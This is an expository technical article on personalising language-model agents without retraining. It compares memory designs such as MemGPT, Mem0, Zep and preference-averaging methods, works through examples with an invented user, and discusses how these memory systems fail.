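# Personalising language-model agents without retraining: written profiles, user knowledge graphs and preference vectors

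## What does it mean to personalise an agent without changing its weights?

Personalising an AI agent means making it behave differently for different people, so that the same request gives each person a result that suits them. These agents run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. The model can only produce text, and it becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the runtime, lets it use tools. When the model writes a call to a tool, such as a calendar search or a shell command, the runtime runs the tool and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. *Memorix* (2026) describes agents repeating this cycle over many turns and many sessions, where a session is one continuous conversation.

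A model's weights $\theta$, also called its parameters, are the numbers that training sets. Given input text $x$, the model uses them to compute $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of each possible continuation $y$. Knowledge about a particular person can therefore be stored in $\theta$ or supplied with $x$. Providers normally run the same $\theta$ for all their customers. Personalisation without retraining leaves $\theta$ unchanged, and the agent keeps a record of each user outside the model and consults it when a request comes in.

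Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, express the idea as a rule for choosing actions. An ordinary agent chooses its next action $a_t$ based on the state of its surroundings $s_t$ (the user's message, a tool's output) and its own working state $h_t$, which they write as $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t)$. A personalised agent also uses $p_u$, which represents the preferences of user $u$, so the rule becomes $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, p_u)$. Because $p_u$ is an input to every choice of action, it can change which tool the agent calls or which plan it follows, as well as the tone of its reply.

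### Why the model forgets

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers to send the full conversation with each request. Chat applications hide this by resending the transcript every time. Both companies can also store the transcript on their own servers, but this changes only where it is kept, and OpenAI still bills the earlier text as input on every turn.

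A new session starts with an empty transcript, and earlier conversations have not changed the weights $\theta$. Unless something outside the model stored the user's preferences, she has to state them again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts this repetition among the main reasons for giving agents a memory.

*User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) traces the idea of keeping a file on each person to the late 1970s, long before language models. Grundy, the program described in Rich's *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979), recommended novels. It asked new users to describe themselves in a few words, guessed the rest from stereotypes (bundles of traits that tend to go together), and recorded its confidence in each guess and the reason for it. At the end of a session it saved the user's entry to a file, which it loaded when that person returned.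 In a small trial with 23 people, users thought they might enjoy 102 of the 141 books that Grundy chose with its user models, compared with 54 of the 114 it picked at random. Online shops began fitting offers to browsing and purchase history in the late 1990s, and recommender systems (software that suggests films, products or articles) continued this personalisation through the 2010s. Among language-model systems, the earliest that *Remember When It Matters* (2026) lists as keeping past experience in natural-language records date from 2023, one by Park and colleagues and one by Packer and colleagues. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have since gained memory that persists between sessions, according to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026).

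### Two costly alternatives

Personalising an agent doesn't strictly require a user record, because the agent could reread everything the person has written, or the provider could train a model on that person's data.

An agent that rereads everything is limited by its context window, the largest number of tokens that one request can hold, input and output together. A token is a fragment of text, about four characters long on average. Anthropic's *Context windows* puts the limit at up to a million tokens for its recent models. If each exchange adds 300 tokens and the application resends all the earlier ones, the thousandth request carries 300,000 tokens. The thousand requests together come to $300 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 1000)$, about 150 million tokens, of which only 300,000 are new. At ten exchanges a day, the history fills a million-token window in eleven months, and an agent that reads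 web pages and tool output will fill it far sooner. Accuracy and recall also fall as the token count grows, an effect that Anthropic's engineers call context rot. Long inputs are slow too. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that run on phones, ranks examples in the prompt as the slowest at answering of the personalisation methods it compares.

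Personalising a model by training means storing weights for each user. *Aplaud* (2026) reports that some researchers have fine-tuned a whole model for each person. A smaller alternative is an adapter, a set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay frozen; the most common type is LoRA. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026), the private adapters used for comparison have 4.19 million parameters per user. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 8 megabytes per user, or 8 terabytes for a million users. Much of this is duplicated across users. In the same paper, 32 directions taken from one group of users' adapters accounted for 54 to 68 per cent of the changes in other users' adapters, compared with less than 1 per cent for random directions.

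Storage is probably a smaller problem than training. Training for one person takes a lot of that person's data, which is often scarce, and it risks overfitting, where the model treats accidents in a few examples as the person's habits. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists both problems, along with the extra computing. According to Augenstein and colleagues, training on a phone is hardly possible because models for phones barely fit in memory even when they are only answering. Adapters are also harder to correct than written records. When a user moves house, somebody can edit one line of a record, but no single place in an adapter holds the old address.

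Gârbacea (2026) makes a case for training in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that prompts can guide surface behaviour but struggle to change the underlying reasoning, and that a limited context window forces summaries that lose information. Gârbacea expects a mixture to work best, with prompts for the immediate context and training for stable long-term preferences.

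### One invented user

Hanna is an invented user. Between March and September she sends her assistant six messages that reveal something about her.

| Date | What Hanna writes |
|---|---|
| 4 March | She has become vegetarian. |
| 21 March | She asks for help polishing an email; the email mentions hay fever. |
| 9 April | She wants short answers. |
| 15 June | She has moved from Leeds to Lisbon. |
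| 2 September | She is eating fish again. |
| 18 September | For legal work she wants full detail. |

An agent that keeps a user record processes the user's messages in a loop: observe, extract, store, update, retrieve and apply. The names of these steps vary. *Agent Memory* (2026), for example, divides much the same work into ingestion, construction, storage, retrieval and maintenance.

Observing means taking in the raw stream of messages, documents and tool results. The designer chooses whether the agent processes one message at a time, a fixed-size chunk or a whole session. Smaller units require more processing runs and give the agent less surrounding text to help it interpret each statement.

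Extraction turns the raw stream into records. The agent might write "On 4 March Hanna wrote that she had become vegetarian", which is an episodic record, a dated account of something that happened in an interaction. Or it might write "Hanna is vegetarian", a semantic record, which states the fact without the event that revealed it. If Hanna starts eating meat again, the semantic record will be out of date but the episodic one will still be true. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) draws nearly the same distinction, between concrete past events and abstracted facts, but usage varies. In *Data Agents* (2026), semantic memory means general knowledge about the world, such as the rules of a database system, and a user's preferences count as episodic.

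The agent then has to store what it extracted, which it can do in several forms. A flat store is a collection of separate notes with no links between them. A profile is a short written summary of the user that usually goes into every prompt, such as "Hanna, lives in Lisbon, prefers short answers". A user knowledge graph is a network whose nodes stand for remembered items and whose typed edges stand for the relations among them. Each statement is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Hanna, lives in, Lisbon). Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, prefer graphs for personal data because separate notes don't explicitly record the connections between facts or the evidence behind them. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a user, computed so that similar items lie close together. A preference vector is an embedding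 of one user's preferences, which the agent infers from her behaviour and can revise as she continues to use the agent.

Updating means revising the store when new evidence arrives: merging duplicates, retiring what no longer holds, sometimes deleting.

Retrieval means choosing which stored records to show the model for the current request. In a common method, the agent embeds the request as a vector $q$, compares it with the embedding $m$ of each record by cosine similarity, $\frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$, and keeps the few records with the highest scores. The similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. If Hanna asks where to have dinner, the agent should retrieve her diet and her city. It probably should not retrieve her hay fever, though that might matter for a garden terrace in May.

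Applying the records is a separate step, because a model can have a note about Hanna's diet in its prompt and still recommend a steakhouse. Her reply then gives the agent something new to observe, which is why Xu and colleagues describe personalisation as a closed loop.

### Where six messages already cause trouble

The hay fever comes up in passing in an email that Hanna wanted polished. She was not telling the assistant about her health, and she may have exaggerated to get out of a picnic. The hay fever could even be somebody else's. Grundy made a similar mistake. In Rich's sample dialogue, a man describes himself as Jewish, and the program infers that he cares about the relationship of man to God. It drops this inference only after he turns down a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun and it asks him why.

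Two of the facts recorded about Hanna go out of date. Replacing Leeds with Lisbon is easy because she names both cities in her June message. Updating her diet is harder, because the agent has to connect her September message, which doesn't mention being vegetarian, with a March record that doesn't contain the word "fish". The new fact also replaces only part of the old one. Hanna may well still avoid meat, so the agent would be wrong to delete "vegetarian" and conclude that she eats everything.

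Hanna's April request for short answers and her September request for full detail both still hold, the first in general and the second for legal work. An agent that lets the newest statement win would overwrite the first and answer even a question about the weather in full detail. Nguyen and colleagues therefore argue against a single newest-wins rule and distinguish three kinds of conflict: a newer state replaces an older one, a user corrects something that was wrong all along, or two apparently contradictory statements are valid in different contexts. Hanna's messages contain no outright correction, but she may make one if the assistant starts mentioning pollen counts.

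### What may be trained, and for whom

An agent can be personalised without changing its weights for each user and still rely on a good deal of training, as long as that training happens once and serves everyone. It is often used for the step that extracts preferences. For their system VARS, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 564,000 examples to extract preferences from dialogue. All users share this extractor, and the models that write replies, compute embeddings and rank notes stay frozen. Apart from stored notes, the system keeps essentially just two vectors of 256 numbers for each user.

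An adapter trained once for the whole population qualifies for the same reason, as does an encoder that maps any user's history to a soft prompt. A soft prompt is a set of vectors placed before the text input that influence the model as words would. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) counts such soft prompts as a form of prompt personalisation, along with written profiles and retrieved records.

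An agent is personalised without changing its weights if the model runs on the same weights for every user and nobody runs a training procedure through it on the individual user's data. Some recent methods meet only the second condition. Augenstein and colleagues use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to produce a personal adapter from examples of a person's writing, with no training on the phone. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) does the same from a written profile or the user's history. These methods fall just outside the definition because each person's model runs on different weights. Augenstein and colleagues would describe their method differently, since they count an added adapter as leaving the model's own parameters untouched.

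Sui and colleagues' method falls outside too, although it fits only eight numbers per user. It learns a large bank of adapter parts from many people and combines them according to the new user's history and the current request. It then tunes the eight numbers on examples from that history, which requires training steps through the language model, and the numbers alter the model's internal computations.

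VARS, which stores 512 numbers per user, still counts as personalisation without changing weights, so size is not the criterion. Its learning rule checks the user's next message after each reply for signs of satisfaction or annoyance, then moves both vectors towards or away from the notes it had just used. Hao and colleagues reasonably call the vectors learned. But the update is simple arithmetic on stored numbers that never passes through a language model, and the vectors only help decide which notes reach the prompt. A definition that ruled out any optimisation for an individual would also be consistent, and it would exclude VARS.

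## How does an agent turn conversations into a written record of the user?

The most complete record of Hanna is the messages she sent, saved with their dates. Anything else an agent writes about her is a shorter version that leaves things out. The usual written forms, from longest to shortest, are the raw log, a summary of each session, a list of extracted facts and a standing profile of a few lines.

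| Form | What it might hold about Hanna | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | All six messages word for word, with dates, among everything else she wrote | Nothing, though six months of other messages separate the fish from the vegetarianism |
| Session summaries | "21 March: polished an email." "18 September: went through a contract in full detail." | Asides. The hay fever probably drops out, because the session was about an email |
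| Extracted facts | "Vegetarian." "Has hay fever." "Wants short answers." "Moved from Leeds to Lisbon." "Eats fish again." "Wants full detail for legal work." | The occasion. Nothing shows that the hay fever came from a draft email |
| Profile | "Lives in Lisbon. Eats fish, probably no meat. Short answers, except on legal work." | Dates, Leeds, the hay fever, and the fact that her diet has changed twice |

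Leaving information out sometimes prevents an error by luck. The summary of 21 March omits a doubtful claim about Hanna's health, while the list of facts records it as certain. An agent can go back and check such a claim only if it has the log, so many designs keep the log and derive the shorter forms from it.

*MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that builds its record of the user in layers, and tests it in a companion chatbot called SiliconFriend. The system saves every conversation with timestamps. A language model summarises each day's events, then condenses the daily summaries into a global one. The model also writes a daily note on the user's personality and merges these notes into an overall portrait. When the user sends a message, the system adds to the prompt the portrait, the global summary, and the old turns and summaries closest to the new message.

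Designers also choose when the agent writes. According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT may extract memories at each turn and Claude at the end of a session. Waiting lets the agent see a remark in context, or see the user take it back later. Writing immediately makes the note available in the same conversation and keeps it from being lost if the user closes the window.

### Ranking notes and letting them fade

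A long log doesn't fit in a prompt, so the agent needs a way to rank its entries. An influential early answer came from *Generative Agents* (2023), whose researchers filled a simulated village with characters run by a language model. Each character keeps a "memory stream", a dated list of observations, and scores every entry against its current situation:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

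Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of in-game hours since the character last retrieved the entry. The language model rates importance from 1 (brushing one's teeth) to 10 (a break-up) when it writes the entry. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the current situation. The system rescales all three to run from 0 to 1, sets every $\alpha$ to 1, and adds as many of the highest-scoring entries to the prompt as will fit.

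Suppose Hanna asks on 20 September where to have dinner, and the agent has not retrieved any of her six records since writing them. The record about legal work is two days old and has a recency of 0.79. The one about fish is 18 days old and has 0.11, and the vegetarian record, at 200 days old, has practically zero. After rescaling, these become 1, 0.15 and 0, so the preference about legal work starts 0.85 points ahead of the fish, even though the question is about dinner. Relevance can add at most one point, which is barely enough to close the gap, so the importance ratings may decide the order. The order hardly matters with six records, because they all fit in the prompt, but it would matter with six thousand. A recency score that halves about every six days suits a village simulation better than an assistant that someone uses for years.

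The scheme has lasted all the same. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use it.

MemoryBank's approach was to let memories fade. Zhong and colleagues borrowed the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in which the retained fraction $R$ of a memory falls with time:

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

Here $t$ is the time elapsed and $S$ is the strength of the memory. $S$ starts at 1 when the user first mentions something. Each time the chatbot recalls the item, $S$ rises by 1 and $t$ resets to 0. If $t$ counts days, an item that never comes up again has an $R$ of 0.37 after one day and about 0.001 after a week. An item the chatbot has recalled four times ($S = 5$) still has an $R$ of 0.25 a week after the last recall.

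Under this rule, the agent would gradually forget Hanna's old diet if she never talked about food, but it would forget a nut allergy just as fast. How often something comes up is a poor guide to whether it is still true or how much harm forgetting it would do. Zhong and colleagues describe this model of forgetting as exploratory and highly simplified, and offer it as an option for AI companions that should seem human.

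### A small profile in the prompt, an archive behind it

An agent can also keep a few lines about the user permanently in its prompt and store the rest elsewhere, retrieving it when needed. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) adapts this idea from operating systems, which make memory appear larger to a program by moving data between fast memory and disk. At the time, the standard GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens.

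MemGPT's prompt has three parts. The first is a set of fixed instructions that describe the memory system. The second, called the working context, is a block of limited size that holds key facts and preferences, which the model edits by calling a function. The third is a queue of recent messages that begins with a running summary of older ones. The model can also search two stores outside the prompt. Recall storage contains every message, and archival storage holds any text the model saves there.

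When the prompt fills, say, 70 per cent of the context window, the system inserts a warning, and the model can use the remaining space to save important information. When the window is full, the system removes a batch of messages, perhaps half the window's worth, and writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The removed messages stay in recall storage.

For Hanna, the working context would look much like the profile in the table above. In September the model would edit the line about her diet. If she later asked when she gave up meat, it could search recall storage and find the message of 4 March. Packer and colleagues' own test suggests that searching recall storage helps considerably. GPT-4 correctly answered 92.5 per cent of questions about details from earlier conversations when it could search the full history, against 32.1 per cent when it had only a summary.

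The weakness of this design is that the agent must decide when to search the archive. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory blindness" for cases where a critical fact is in the archive but the agent has no sign that it exists. Suppose Hanna's hay fever is recorded only in the archive and she asks in May for a restaurant with a garden. Nothing in the short profile would prompt the agent to check for allergies. A designer can move the hay fever into the profile, but then has to decide whether her knee, her landlord and her sister's birthday belong there too.

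MemGPT later became Letta. According to *Context Cartography* (2026), Letta keeps the "core memory" blocks in every prompt and uses background processes to periodically reorganise the stored material.

### Mem0, and what it does with the fish

In MemGPT, the model that talks to the user also writes the record. Mem0, a memory layer that developers attach to their own agents, instead runs a separate two-phase procedure on each exchange (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025).

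In the extraction phase, a language model receives the newest pair of messages, usually one from the user and one from the assistant. It also receives a summary of the conversation so far and the ten messages before the pair, so it can work out what "there" or "the other one" refers to. It then writes a list of candidate facts drawn only from the new pair.

In the update phase, the system embeds each candidate and fetches the ten most similar facts from the store. The model then compares the candidate with those facts and picks one of four operations. ADD creates a new record, UPDATE enriches an existing one, DELETE removes a record that the candidate contradicts, and NOOP (no operation) leaves the store unchanged.

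On 4 March, Hanna's store holds nothing about food, so the system adds "Hanna is vegetarian". On 2 September, the extraction phase produces "Hanna is eating fish again". The system easily finds the March record because the store holds fewer than ten facts and it fetches all of them. (In a store of thousands, finding it would depend on the embeddings placing fish and vegetarianism close together, which they probably would.) The hard part is choosing which operation to apply.

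| Operation | What the store holds about her diet afterwards | Likely result at dinner |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | "Vegetarian" (4 March) and "eating fish again" (2 September) | Good, if the answering model compares the dates and realises that the second note only loosens the first |
| UPDATE | "Eating fish again" in place of "vegetarian" | Possibly a steakhouse |
| DELETE | Nothing | Anything at all |
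| NOOP | "Vegetarian" | No fish |

The DELETE row follows from Chhikara and colleagues' pseudocode, which checks whether a new fact contradicts an old one before checking whether it adds to it. Vegetarians don't eat fish, so the new fact would naturally be read as a contradiction. The DELETE branch then removes the old record and stops without adding the new fact. An implementation could easily add the new fact after the deletion, and the graph variant of Mem0 marks outdated relations as invalid instead of removing them.

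The UPDATE branch can also fail, because it replaces the old record only if the new fact carries more information, and "eating fish again" arguably carries less than "vegetarian". The result therefore depends on the extraction phase. If the model used the conversation summary there to write "Hanna is vegetarian but now eats fish", UPDATE would store the correct record.

Mem0 has since abandoned this procedure. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes an April 2026 redesign that uses a single model call and only adds memories. The company found that overwriting memories sometimes erased key information and that deleting them sometimes removed facts that mattered later. If a user moves to another city, the store now keeps both cities. The change also roughly halved extraction time. Mem0's *Platform* documentation warns developers that the number of memories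 will grow instead of levelling off, and the system relies on ranking at retrieval time to favour current facts.

*HabitusMem* (2026) criticises both overwriting old entries and only adding new ones. Overwriting erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one that the user has merely withdrawn, while a store that never overwrites can hold contradictory entries. The paper proposes storing beliefs about the user together with their evidence, and revising them as new interactions arrive. Mem0's own results give the second objection some support, since in its test with a million tokens of history it scored lowest on resolving contradictions. Adding is still safer than overwriting, because an agent can work out what happened from two conflicting notes but not after deleting one of them.

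### Notes on how to help

Mem0 stores facts about the world, mostly about the user, but these don't produce general conclusions by themselves. In *Generative Agents*, a character called Klaus was asked whom he would most like to spend an hour with. He picked the neighbour he ran into most often, because his raw observations showed only frequency. *Generative Agents* addresses this with reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, the system shows the model the character's 100 latest records and asks for three questions they could answer. It then retrieves records for each question and has the model write conclusions that cite their evidence. With a reflection that he was passionate about research, Klaus chose Maria, who was also doing research.

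In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), the agent reflects on its conversation with the user after each session. It writes down what the user prefers, when the preference applies and which actions satisfied it, then merges this into its existing notes. The next session begins with the notes in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation), and at every turn a language model also picks out the parts relevant to the current exchange.

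In a comparison of Mem0 with reflection, one of Mem0's memories was a point about evaluating communication with parents, taken from an earlier answer by the assistant. A comparable note from reflection was that the user likes a narrative style and several workable approaches to a problem.

For Hanna, a stored fact might be "wants short answers". A reflection might be "Answer in two sentences, except on contracts, where you should go clause by clause and include the reasoning. Don't ask which she wants." Hanna could confirm or deny the fact, but the reflection is advice to the agent, so the test is whether the next session runs more smoothly. A reflection can also draw on patterns across messages, such as her habit of ignoring the last paragraph of every reply.

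*DyadMem* (2026) makes the same separation in its storage. Facts and the user's profile have their own record types, and other types hold the agent's identity, methods and knowledge. Its prompt for revising the store lets the model delete a record only if something in the new session explicitly supersedes, corrects, contradicts, absorbs or withdraws it. The model must also preserve conditions and exceptions that still hold, such as Hanna's exception for legal work, which a careless merge would lose.

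A bad reflection probably does more damage than a bad fact, because it sits in the system prompt and affects every reply. Some models write poor reflections. Mehri and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly fewer tasks with its own notes than without any. They then trained it to write better notes, using a second model to reward it for covering every preference that simulated users had insisted on. After this training, which only has to be done once for all users, the notes helped.

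### Averaging a preference that moves

Some preferences are matters of degree, and a sentence such as "wants short answers" doesn't record how short, or whether the preferred length is changing. The method in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) tracks five properties of the conversation as numbers or categories, and keeps two averages for each: tone, reply length, emotional tone, density of information and formality.

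The sliding-window average is the plain mean of the last $W$ observations $p$:

$$\text{SW}_t = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{i=t-W+1}^{t} p_i$$

The exponential moving average blends the newest observation into the previous average:

$$\text{EMA}_t = \beta \cdot \text{EMA}_{t-1} + (1-\beta) \cdot p_t$$

Note that $\beta$ is the weight on the old value. A weight of 0.3 on the newest observation therefore means $\beta = 0.7$.

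Suppose Hanna has long preferred replies of 400 words and now wants 100. With $\beta = 0.7$, the moving average after the first new session is $0.7 \times 400 + 0.3 \times 100 = 310$. A three-session window gives $(400 + 400 + 100)/3 = 300$. The table follows both averages for four sessions. It also covers the case where Hanna wanted 100 words only once, because she was reading on her phone, and then goes back to 400.

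| Session | Lasting change: moving average | Lasting change: window | One-off: moving average | One-off: window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 300 | 310 | 300 |
| 2 | 247 | 200 | 337 | 300 |
| 3 | 203 | 100 | 356 | 300 |
| 4 | 172 | 100 | 369 | 400 |

When the change is lasting, the window adapts much faster. It reaches 100 words in the third session, when the moving average is still at 203. When the short session was a one-off, the window stays 100 words too low for three sessions and then recovers fully. The moving average starts to recover at once, so most of its error comes early, but it never recovers completely. The shortfalls over all later sessions add up to 300 words for both methods.

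Sun and colleagues combine the two averages as $\lambda \cdot \text{SW} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{EMA}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined values for the lasting change are 305, 224 and 151. They justify the mix on statistical grounds, arguing that the weight should favour the less noisy average.

The gap between the two averages also helps detect a lasting change. When the change lasts, the gap grows from 10 words to 47 and then 103. After a one-off, it grows from 10 to 37 to 56 and then shrinks. No method could tell the two cases apart after the first session, since the data are identical, but by the third the gap is nearly twice as large when the change is real. Sun and colleagues divide the gap by a measure of how variable the averages are, and when the result passes a threshold, the system can rewrite its instructions to the model. It does this by converting each number into a label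 such as "brief" or "detailed" and putting the labels into the prompt, so the model itself doesn't need to change.

Two features of the design are worrying. First, the system measures length from the assistant's own recent replies, so if Hanna asks for short answers and the assistant keeps writing long ones, the recorded "preference" stays long. In this way, an assistant could mistake its own habits for hers. Second, the averages ignore context. If Hanna wants 80 words about the weather and 800 about a lease, an average suits neither, and a written note specifying when each length applies would serve her better.

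There is little evidence that the method works well for replying to people. Sun and colleagues ran their main tests on questions about long conversations, which mostly measure recall. They tested style on a single five-turn dialogue they wrote themselves, in which the user switches from jokes to quantum computing. GPT-4 and ten human annotators rated the replies much higher with the method than without it.

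### What goes wrong in the writing

The most common error is leaving out facts. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) attributes this to compression, since a model can lose a fact just by shortening the text but has to add something false to invent one. Even in the most reliable system it tested, 8 per cent of updates left out something important, while about one in ten thousand contained invented content.

Other tests give much worse figures. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) generated long conversations for 20 fictional users, listed the facts that a system should store, and checked what several commercial and open-source products had stored against the list. An older version of Mem0 captured 43 per cent of the facts and Memobase captured 15 per cent. Only MemOS captured more than 60 per cent, with 74 per cent, and several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company behind it. Most of the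 systems also missed more than half of the later changes to users' facts, largely because they had never stored the original fact.

The systems in the same test also recorded many false notes. Mem0 wrote 16,291 notes, of which 10,556 matched something on the list, and the matching notes scored 86 per cent for accuracy. The published figures imply that the rest scored only about 14 per cent. Some false notes came from the assistant. Chen and colleagues had it mention untrue things about the user, which the user never confirmed. Memobase ignored 81 per cent of these. MemOS, which caught the most facts, also recorded the most false statements, ignoring only 45 per cent. Mem0's redesign now gives the agent's statements the same weight as the user's, which helps it record actions such as "I've booked your flight" but may make this error more common.

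Besides omitting or inventing facts, an agent can distort them. *MemFail* (2026) counts it as an error when "sushi" becomes "Asian food", since the agent could no longer name the preference. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a user who had come to love parrots mentioned an earlier dislike of them, and the system stored the dislike. Rewriting makes distortion worse. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) put memories through repeated rounds of extraction and merging, and measured the share that misstated how certain something was, for example by recording a plan as a fact. Between the first writing and the fourth round, this share rose from 16 to 78 per cent with Google's Gemma model and from 12 to 93 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. This is a strong reason to go back to the log when updating a summary, instead of summarising the previous summary as MemGPT and MemoryBank do. If Hanna had written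 in March that she was thinking of becoming vegetarian, the record might have listed her as vegetarian after a few rounds.

Real memory stores look more accurate than these tests suggest, though still far from error-free. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved, from the data of 80 volunteers. GPT-4o checked each memory against the user's messages and judged that 77 per cent restated or paraphrased them and 14 per cent were reasonable inferences. Another 5 per cent had weak support and 4 per cent had none, although some of those may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. When one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That's a fair guess, but the person could have been asking for someone else. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses 2,500 real conversations, likewise found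 that models are unreliable at inferring traits that users only imply.

Moods are harder to police, because a note about a mood can be accurate on the day it is written. Just over half of the memories that Dash and colleagues studied contained something psychological, mostly wishes and goals. Emotions appeared in 14 per cent of that half, including a note that a user had been feeling lonely at times. Such a note may be out of date within days, but it gives the agent no sign of when to stop being gentle. MemoryBank is prone to treating a passing mood as a lasting trait, because it prompts the model to summarise the user's "personality traits and emotions" from a day's dialogue and then combines the daily summaries into a general portrait, so a user who has one bad week could be recorded as an anxious person.

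The extraction prompt in *MemBubble* (2026) is meant to prevent this. It tells the model not to store momentary emotions, passing states or one-off requests, and every memory must include a word-for-word quotation from the user. These rules would have excluded Nirvana, but they would probably allow Hanna's hay fever, because the email was part of her message and supplies the quotation.

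## How is a knowledge graph of one user built, corrected and searched?

A user knowledge graph links facts that a flat store keeps separate. The system splits each message into triples, and triples that mention the same thing share a node.

### From messages to triples

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial memory service that builds such a graph, and includes the prompts it uses. A language model reads each new message together with the four before it and lists the entities, always starting with the speaker. Dates, actions and relations don't become nodes. The model then checks its list for invented or missing entities. Finally, it writes facts that each link two different entities and have a short label, such as WORKS_FOR, and a sentence with the details.

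Hanna's two March messages might give this graph:

| Triple | Source |
|---|---|
| (Hanna, FOLLOWS_DIET, vegetarian) | Message of 4 March |
| (Hanna, HAS_CONDITION, hay fever) | Message of 21 March |

The two triples look equally certain until someone follows the link to the message of 21 March and finds that the hay fever was mentioned in a draft email. This check is possible because Zep keeps every raw message as its own node, with links in both directions. Zep's documentation page *Context Graph overview* warns that such a link identifies the source but doesn't guarantee that the source or the fact is correct.

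The system also has to recognise when two names mean the same entity. Hanna's six messages barely test this, because Hanna is the only entity that recurs in them. Suppose she also writes in July that her sister can't eat nuts, and in August that Marta has booked a flight to Lisbon. Unless the system works out that Marta is the sister, the graph will store them as two people and won't connect the allergy to Marta.

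Zep turns each new name into an embedding of 1,024 numbers and fetches existing entities with similar names. It also runs a word search over the names and short summaries of existing entities. The language model then reads the candidates alongside the conversation, decides whether the new entity duplicates an old one and, if so, keeps the most complete name. "Marta" and "my sister" are not similar in spelling or meaning, so Zep probably can't merge them until Hanna writes "my sister Marta".

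The graph variant of Mem0 (Chhikara et al.) uses a simpler rule. It compares the embedding of each new entity with those of the existing nodes, and reuses a node if the similarity passes a fixed threshold. If the threshold is too high, the graph may keep "Lisbon" and "Lisboa" as separate cities. A worse error is possible when the threshold is too low, because the graph may merge Hanna's sister Marta with a colleague called Martha and record Marta's nut allergy for the colleague.

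### Closing a fact without erasing it

Zep's graph has three layers. The bottom layer holds the raw messages, called episodes. The middle layer holds entities and the facts that connect them. The top layer holds communities, which are clusters of closely connected entities, each with a summary written by a model. A new entity joins the community that most of its neighbours belong to. This takes little computation, but the communities slowly diverge from those a full computation would give, so Zep has to rebuild them from time to time. Communities would do little for Hanna's handful of facts, but after some years there might be one for her work and one for her friends in Lisbon.

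Every fact in the middle layer has four dates. The fact became true in the world at $t_{\text{valid}}$ and stopped being true at $t_{\text{invalid}}$. Zep recorded it at $t'_{\text{created}}$ and marked it as out of date at $t'_{\text{expired}}$.

The two pairs of dates differ when people report things late. If Hanna had written on 15 June that she moved to Lisbon two weeks earlier, Zep would count back from the date of the message and date the Lisbon fact from 1 June, though it entered the graph on 15 June. Anyone checking why the assistant recommended a bakery in Leeds on 8 June could see that Hanna had already left but the system had no record of it yet.

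When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related existing facts and looks for contradictions whose periods overlap. On 2 September the new fact is that Hanna eats fish. The vegetarian fact is still open, so the periods overlap, and Zep sets its $t_{\text{invalid}}$ to the $t_{\text{valid}}$ of the fish fact. The old edge stays in the graph with an end date. After September the graph looks like this:

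| Triple | Source | Held from | Held until |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Hanna, FOLLOWS_DIET, vegetarian) | 4 March | 4 March | 2 September |
| (Hanna, HAS_CONDITION, hay fever) | 21 March | 21 March | |
| (Hanna, PREFERS, short answers) | 9 April | 9 April | |
| (Hanna, LIVES_IN, Leeds) | 15 June | unknown | 15 June |
| (Hanna, LIVES_IN, Lisbon) | 15 June | 15 June | |
| (Hanna, EATS, fish) | 2 September | 2 September | |
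| (Hanna, PREFERS, full detail for legal work) | 18 September | 18 September | |

Hanna mentions Leeds only when she leaves, so the graph stores her time there with an end date from the start. The overlap test also keeps an old home from replacing her current one. If she says in October that she lived in Porto as a student, that period ended long ago and doesn't overlap with her time in Lisbon, so the graph keeps Lisbon as her current home.

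Closing the edge avoids the worst outcome of Mem0's old procedure, which could delete the vegetarian record and store nothing in its place. But no open edge now records that Hanna avoids meat, because the extraction in March combined avoiding meat and avoiding fish into one word, "vegetarian". If the graph had held (Hanna, AVOIDS, meat) and (Hanna, AVOIDS, fish) instead, the September message would have closed only the fish edge. Zep's published prompts don't include an instruction to split facts this finely.

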